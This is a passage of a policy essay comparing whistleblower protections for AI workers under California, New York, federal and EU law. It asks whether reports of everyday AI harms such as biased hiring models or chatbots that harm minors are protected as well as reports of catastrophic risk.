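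The case of Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, shows the risk more clearly, but its facts are more disputed. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that she had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that she had also raised child-safety concerns within weeks of her dismissal. OpenAI says that her firing had nothing to do with her concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone.

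Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody fired after reporting a harm can prove the firing was retaliation, and that the employees who remain draw a lesson from this. Retaliation is hard to prove, but California's test shifts much of the burden of proof to the company. It does so only if the law protects the worker's disclosure, so that protection matters a great deal.

People who warn of larger dangers lose their jobs too. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI attributed the firings to a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

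Insiders may not be the best source of information about a harm, even if they see it first. Bloch-Wehba compares them to fire alarms because they draw lawmakers to a scandal, and lawmakers may then neglect slower problems such as the lack of a comprehensive privacy law. Who speaks up also depends on who can take the risk. She cites research suggesting that women are more likely than men to report wrongdoing and more likely to suffer retaliation for it. She proposes both encouraging whistleblowers and requiring companies to disclose more.

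### Does existing law already protect these reports?

The main objection to equal protection is that everyday harms are already covered. Discrimination and consumer fraud are illegal, so Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports them. It is generally legal to build a model that might escape its developer's control, so SB 53 had to protect reports of that danger separately. In San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Wiener said the act protects reports about "a safety practice that may not violate the law". *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post, calls California's general protections "pretty robust".

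In one respect, a worker who reports bias is better off than one who fears a catastrophe. Any employee of any company can report illegal discrimination, whereas SB 53's danger standard covers only certain staff at a few developers. Luskin, although she wants broader protection, points out that California workers can also sue over a firing that violates public policy, without meeting SB 53's thresholds. But courts look for that policy in a constitution, statute or regulation, so such a lawsuit doesn't help much when a harm is legal.

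The objection is weaker when a worker can't tell whether a harm is legal. Suppose a California engineer made the same report as Jones. A sexualized image in response to "car accident" probably breaks no law. Advertising the tool as safe for children while knowing it produces such images might be deceptive and therefore illegal. So her protection could depend on whether she emphasizes the images or the advertising in her letter. An engineer writing to her manager might not know to mention the advertising, as a lawyer would.

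Bloch-Wehba describes how American workers already have to recast their concerns to fit the law. The Dodd-Frank Act protects and can reward people who report securities violations to the SEC, so a worker worried about a harmful product may do best to report that her company misled investors about it. Christopher Wylie revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target voters. Bloch-Wehba found no statute that would have protected him if the company had tried to enforce his nondisclosure agreement. In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing* (2024), she calls the existing protections "partial and haphazard".

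Federal policy has made it less certain that some kinds of discrimination count as violations. Under disparate-impact rules, a company can be liable for a practice that hurts one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. These rules matter for AI because software has no intentions and its developers rarely set out to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

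The order did not repeal the federal statute on employment discrimination, which covers unequal effects, and California has its own employment rules. An engineer there who finds that hiring software rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, for no reason connected to the job, can still reasonably believe that using it is illegal. She keeps her protection as a whistleblower, but the federal government is unlikely to investigate her report. Outside employment, more of the federal rules on unequal effects are agency regulations, which an administration can rewrite without Congress. If it does, a worker whose company's software shortchanges patients or borrowers might have no clear violation to report.

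Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, argue that insiders "may now be the only ones left" to expose AI's risks as federal oversight shrinks. The eight suits against OpenAI suggest that this was too pessimistic, but state attorneys general need evidence, and insiders are one source of it.

Contractors are unprotected whether they report everyday harms or catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Section 1102.5 covers only employees, although AI companies often use contractors to attack their models in search of flaws and to evaluate their safety. In the Bloomberg interview, Gebru described a worker who had labeled disturbing output from OpenAI's models for between one and two dollars an hour, and said that companies outsource such work to avoid accountability. Workers like this see many everyday harms. But SB 53 also excludes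 contractors, so the gap is a reason to protect more people but doesn't show that California treats everyday harms worse than catastrophic ones.

The remaining harms are those a worker knows to be legal, and California's danger standard covers them only if the risk is catastrophic.

### Should protection depend on the size of an incident?

SB 53's single-incident rule misses harm that builds up one user at a time, as when a chatbot encourages many teenagers to starve themselves. Hiring software can cause similar harm, because employers that use the same vendor's algorithm may all reject the same applicant. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* criticized an early draft on related grounds, arguing that a law limited to large general-purpose models would miss specialized systems that could do great harm.

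A threshold also affects what the public finds out. Bloch-Wehba argues that if a statute protects people who report financial fraud but not those who report data breaches, the public will probably learn more about fraud. She wrote this before SB 53, but her reasoning suggests that Californians will hear more about weapons and runaway models than about legal but harmful products, regardless of which does more damage.

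A reasonable argument for treating catastrophes differently is that nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic afterward, so preventing one justifies tolerating more false alarms. This is a good reason for regulators to investigate reports of catastrophic risks first. It is a weaker reason to let an employer fire someone for reporting a smaller danger, because protecting her does not take protection away from anyone else. Protecting her does burden the employer, though, and a minor harm may not justify that burden.

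Some workers at leading AI companies have sought whistleblower protection for a wider range of harms than SB 53 covers. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Its list of risks begins with "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" and continues with manipulation and misinformation, although people usually associate the letter with extinction. The signatories say that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. They ask companies to stop retaliating over "risk-related" criticism, and do not limit this request to risks that could cause a minimum number of casualties.

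*The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a Northwestern University center that studies the safety of machine intelligence, criticized the letter's signatories for dwelling on nondisclosure agreements instead of warning about bias, misinformation and loss of control. This seems unfair, since a worker bound to silence can't give a detailed warning about any of these problems.

Wiener replies to critics of SB 53 that one bill need not do everything. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, quotes him as saying the bill "was never intended to cover the field". Wiener listed discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams as risks that other bills had addressed. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), he again did not claim that the act contained everything one could want, and said lawmakers should never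 consider the work finished.

This is a better answer to the charge that SB 53 is a bad law than to the charge that California's whistleblower protection has a gap. One of those other bills, AB 2930, would have required AI developers to assess their systems' impact and send the results to the state's Civil Rights Department. It would also have made discriminatory AI illegal in housing, finance, insurance and healthcare, with fines of $25,000 per violation. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it in 2024 after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment, KQED reported. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied against it, along with nearly 100 companies from other industries.

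AB 2930's failure mattered to whistleblowers even though the bill was not a whistleblower bill. Like SB 53's publication rules, its duties would have given employees more violations to report. An engineer could have reported a missing impact assessment, for example, without showing that anyone suffered discrimination. Wiener's approach of one bill per risk can therefore close the gap only if the other bills pass.

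Bauer-Kahan, who helped add the whistleblower protections to SB 1047, argued in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* that they should not stop at "the known risks of advanced AI". She had in mind harms that nobody can yet predict. A statute that lists types of incident would leave these out, along with the everyday harms its drafters chose to omit.

The alternative is to protect reports of any serious harm, but then someone has to decide which harms are serious. Critics of SB 53 don't agree on a list. Myers West mentioned pay and healthcare when she discussed the earlier bill, while critics cited by LAist fault SB 53 for leaving out environmental damage and disinformation. Bias can be hard to measure even within one field. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), many audits find that models favor women, but the direction of the bias may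 depend on how the job description and the task are worded. Two careful engineers could therefore report opposite biases in the same model.

Sayidali and colleagues answer that "substantial and specific" danger is a familiar standard. Federal law has used it for decades, and courts have not required a catastrophe. But as they acknowledge, the federal statute covers government employees, so it offers limited guidance on disputes inside a software company. It also refers to danger to public health and safety, which fits a chatbot that encourages self-harm much better than software that denies someone a job interview.

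A broad standard might also turn ordinary disagreements into protected disclosures. Product teams argue constantly about what to launch, and a company could fear that anyone who lost such an argument and was later laid off would have a retaliation claim. Gandhi's worry that too many people would use the protections unfairly is stronger for a broad standard than for SB 53's short list of catastrophes. Beiermeister's case shows how hard it could be to separate disagreements from disclosures, since opposing sexual content in a chatbot is partly a judgment about what sort of product to sell. But a law could protect a report that gives evidence of a specific danger, such as test results showing that the age check lets through one 14-year-old in ten, without protecting policy disagreements, such as the view that an adult mode is a bad idea.

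## How could a law protect reports of all serious harms?

A legislature can protect reports of dangers that break no law, or it can outlaw more harms so that the usual protection for reporting violations covers them. New York and a pending federal bill take the first approach, and the European Union mostly takes the second.

### New York already has a danger standard

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers current and former employees in every industry, and many independent contractors. Since January 2022, it has protected workers who report conduct they reasonably believe either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before then, the conduct generally had to be an actual violation that also endangered the public. If a worker wins a retaliation case, the court can order reinstatement, back pay, attorney's fees and, for willful retaliation,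 punitive damages.

New York's counterpart to SB 53, the RAISE Act, relies on this general law instead of adding its own whistleblower rules. From January 2027, the act will require large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents quickly, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Under Section 740, an employee can report a violation of these duties or a serious danger that the RAISE Act doesn't cover.

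In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to send in reports through an anonymous online portal. It is unclear how much she wants reports of dangers that are legal. According to FingerLakes1.com, she asked for reports of "unsafe or illegal" practices, but according to *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026), she is looking for companies that may be skirting state law. FingerLakes1.com lists AI safety disclosure, data security, privacy, hacking and fraud as areas of law, but not discrimination, although the office also has authority over "other illegal conduct".

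A worker who uses the portal may not be protected, because Section 740 generally protects a report to the government only if the worker first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and gave the company a chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger, likely destruction of evidence, and conduct that could endanger a minor's welfare. A worker can therefore go straight to the attorney general about a chatbot that sexualizes children, but usually can't do so about a biased hiring model unless she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and won't act.

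Illinois has a similar rule. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that the rule protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. But most companies that build the leading models are headquartered in California, and an engineer in San Francisco generally can't use either law.

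### What the federal bill would add

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend a danger standard to AI workers nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. One sponsor, Senator Chris Coons (2025), shares Bloch-Wehba's concern that tech companies know far more about their products than outsiders do.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

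Unlike SB 53, the bill has no computing threshold. It applies to anyone in commerce who pays for a person's work, and it covers the use of AI as well as its development. It would apply to a startup that turns another company's model into hiring software, or to a hospital that uses AI to rank patients. The bill has covered independent contractors since its original text, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them.

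The definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A company might therefore argue that an image generator built into office software falls outside the law. A worker could answer that another part of the definition of AI covers machine-learning techniques in general, without this exclusion.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a bigger problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This somewhat overstates the worker's burden, since she needs only a reasonable belief. But if a tester discovers that a chatbot encourages self-harm and tells her manager the same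 day, the company has not yet failed to respond, so it could argue that her first report was unprotected. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, which seems right.

A worker who wins would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages, including legal costs. This would settle the question about damages that SB 53 leaves open. She would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days.

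The bill borrows this complaint procedure from aviation law, which gives workers only 90 days to complain. The bill's own six-year limit applies to lawsuits, but a worker can sue only after complaining to the department, so one who waits four months could lose both options. The aviation procedure also lets the department order a worker back into her job while the case continues, which already provides some of the temporary relief that Gitau and colleagues ask for.

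Rights under the bill override gag clauses and agreements that would force a worker into arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the bill covers reports to officials and within the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups. They add that it probably wouldn't protect reports of "highly speculative future harms" either.

### The EU protects reports of broken rules

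The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act, the bloc's main AI law, since August 2, 2026. It uses a loose violation standard, because a "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, some of which provide more protection.

The directive covers far more people than American laws do. It extends to contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, unpaid trainees and job applicants. Whistleblowers can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove it had another reason.

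How much an AI worker can report depends on which parts of the AI Act are in force. Its bans on certain practices, such as exploiting people's age or disability to manipulate them in ways that cause significant harm, have applied since February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Chatbot providers must now also make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

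But to relieve businesses, the EU postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028. Until December 2027, an employee who finds that her company never tested its hiring model for bias has no breach of those duties to report, so the delay also postponed protection for whistleblowers, at least on this subject.

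### Four reports under five laws

In each example in the table, an employee gives test results to a suitable government agency, after telling her manager if the law requires it. The table gives an estimate of whether each law would protect her. The estimates for the federal bill assume that Congress passes it as introduced and that the company did nothing after hearing of the problem.

| Report | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | New York law | Federal bill | EU law |
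|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model rejects older applicants | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Uncertain until December 2027 |
| A companion chatbot sexualizes minors | Probably | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| A chatbot feeds users' delusions | Uncertain | No | Probably | Probably | Uncertain |
| A company suppresses a paper on bias in a lawful product | Probably not | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

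The hiring model is an easy case in California and New York, where age discrimination is illegal and a worker needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken. Federal law is less helpful because two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over unintended effects, so a company could argue that its model broke no federal law. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill does not cover violations of state law, even though states are regulating AI faster than Congress. In Europe, the worker might have to rely on data protection rules about automated decisions, because the directive's list of subjects does not include employment discrimination.

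California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users the operators know are minors, or telling those users to engage in sexual conduct. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a failure to take these measures, because she is reporting a violation. If the chatbot only engages in romantic role-play with a 13-year-old, it may not violate SB 243, and the employee would be safer reporting it in New York.

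A danger standard makes the most difference for delusions. California's SB 243 requires a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, but not for a chatbot that agrees with a user who believes he is being followed. An employee in California might have to find a misleading safety claim to report instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect her if her company is publicly traded and its conduct amounts to securities fraud, Bloomberg Government notes. In New York she could report the danger itself. The company might reply that the users were already ill, or that harm to a few individuals is not a danger to the public, so transcripts or test results showing a pattern would help her case.

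No law in the table gives a researcher a right to publish. A danger standard might protect her if she took the suppressed findings to an agency, depending on the product. She would have a specific danger to health to report if the paper showed that a hospital algorithm sends Black kidney patients for treatment too late, but not if it showed that an image generator draws every doctor as a white man. Psychiatric harm probably counts as a danger to "public health or safety", but a refused loan or a demeaning stereotype probably doesn't.

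Lawmakers could add civil rights or serious economic loss to the list of dangers, but so far states have mostly made reports of these harms safer indirectly, by imposing legal duties on companies. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers or applicants. An engineer there can report such AI as a violation of the law without having to call it a danger.

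### Do other industries show that broad protection works?

Congress has often written whistleblower laws for a single sector, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the federal bill in that tradition. Three transport laws are useful comparisons because each sets a different limit on which reports it protects.

Aviation workers may report violations of federal safety rules, orders and standards. This is a violation standard, but regulators have written so many rules for aircraft that most serious dangers probably involve breaking one. Car workers may also report a defect, so an engineer who finds that an airbag fails in cold weather doesn't need to identify a rule against it. Rail workers may report a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, which is close to a danger standard.

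Congress evidently thinks private companies can live with protection for reports of hazards, and Bullock and Arnold cite the rail law as a precedent for the AI bill. The rail law is a good precedent for reports about a chatbot that encourages self-harm. It is a weaker one for most everyday AI harms because AI companies have few shared standards for what makes a conversation hazardous, while railroad workers and managers largely agree on what a broken signal is. The aviation law, by contrast, suggests that a violation standard can work well once an industry has detailed rules.

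Evidence on the misuse of whistleblower laws is limited. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley. It dismissed many because the worker was employed by a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself, and Congress later changed the law to cover such workers. The dismissal rate therefore doesn't measure how many workers acted in bad faith. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, which shows that insiders supply valuable information but not how much time the agency spends on worthless tips.

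Bullock and Arnold call these laws "minimally burdensome" because a company complies by not retaliating. That description fits companies that never have to dismiss anyone who has filed a report, but others will have to document their reasons and sometimes defend them in court. This is a real burden, though a modest one compared with licensing or mandatory audits. The existing safeguards against bad claims are mild. The aviation procedure lets the department make a worker pay up to $1,000 of her employer's legal fees for a frivolous complaint, and the EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

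Comparing the number and outcome of New York's retaliation lawsuits before and after its law changed in 2022 would test the fear of a flood of claims better than any analogy with railroads.

### Outside testers, equity and gag clauses

Even a broad danger standard would leave some insiders unprotected. Sayidali and colleagues warn that an AI company can revoke the access of an outside tester who finds something inconvenient. The federal bill protects only people whom an employer pays. If a nonprofit tests a developer's model without payment, the bill stops the nonprofit from firing its researcher for reporting a harm, but probably doesn't stop the developer from revoking the nonprofit's access.

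Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This would help invited testers, but not academics who investigate a public chatbot uninvited. Protecting these academics is harder because companies need to be able to ban abusive users. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to end someone's access.

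Equity, meaning shares or similar stakes in the company, is a second source of pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The federal bill does not mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues call the case law on recovering lost equity thin and contested.

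They cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court ignored equity but doubled the rest, as the bill requires, a fired engineer would still recover 86% to 112% of her full pay for the period. The bill's omission of equity therefore matters less for future pay than for equity she has already earned, which can be worth several times her salary and which she can often sell only when the company permits. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that explicitly defines taking back equity as retaliation, which would address the risk of losing earned equity more directly than including equity in back pay.

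Gag clauses can deter workers from reporting even when the clauses are void. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reports because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The federal bill would help a worker whose company tried to enforce such a clause, but it wouldn't punish the company for writing it. An SEC rule, by contrast, forbids companies to impede reports to the agency, and a company can be punished for such a clause even if it silenced nobody. One case ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues want the same rule for AI companies. A milder remedy is to tell workers what they may discuss, as SB 331 requires.

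Trade secrets may be the hardest part. The Institute for Law & AI explains that federal law gives workers immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Reporting a danger that breaks no law does not qualify. The AI bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting and does not amend the trade secret rule, so a company might argue that a worker who handed over confidential test results about such a danger did not act lawfully. A short amendment extending the immunity to reports of danger would fix this.

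### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still in the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill. A release from Senator Chuck Grassley lists the National Consumers League, the National Employment Law Project and Young People's Alliance among the bill's supporters, so groups concerned with everyday harms support it as well as AI safety groups.

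Its best chance may be the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to that bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On November 17, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still urging Congress to pass the final bill. The amendment may not make it into the final text, and bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

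The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it in June as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Samp, Tobey and colleagues confirm in *US Federal* that the 269-page draft includes whistleblower protections. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" among the defined terms, both of which SB 53 also uses. If the draft's whistleblower section depends on these terms as SB 53's does, it will not cover most everyday harms.

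The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. That could leave workers with fewer state violations to report, even if the whistleblower statutes survived. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. In July Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. Its subjects include audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is unclear how the new bill affects the draft's whistleblower protections.

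A newer proposal fits consumer harm better. Trahan, Jan Schakowsky and Tom Kean Jr. introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act in October 2026, according to Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the FTC, and give them incentives to come forward. It uses a violation standard and isn't specific to AI. But an engineer in Shane Jones's position, whose company advertised an image generator as safe for children despite known risks, could report this to the FTC as deceptive marketing without showing that anyone was in danger.
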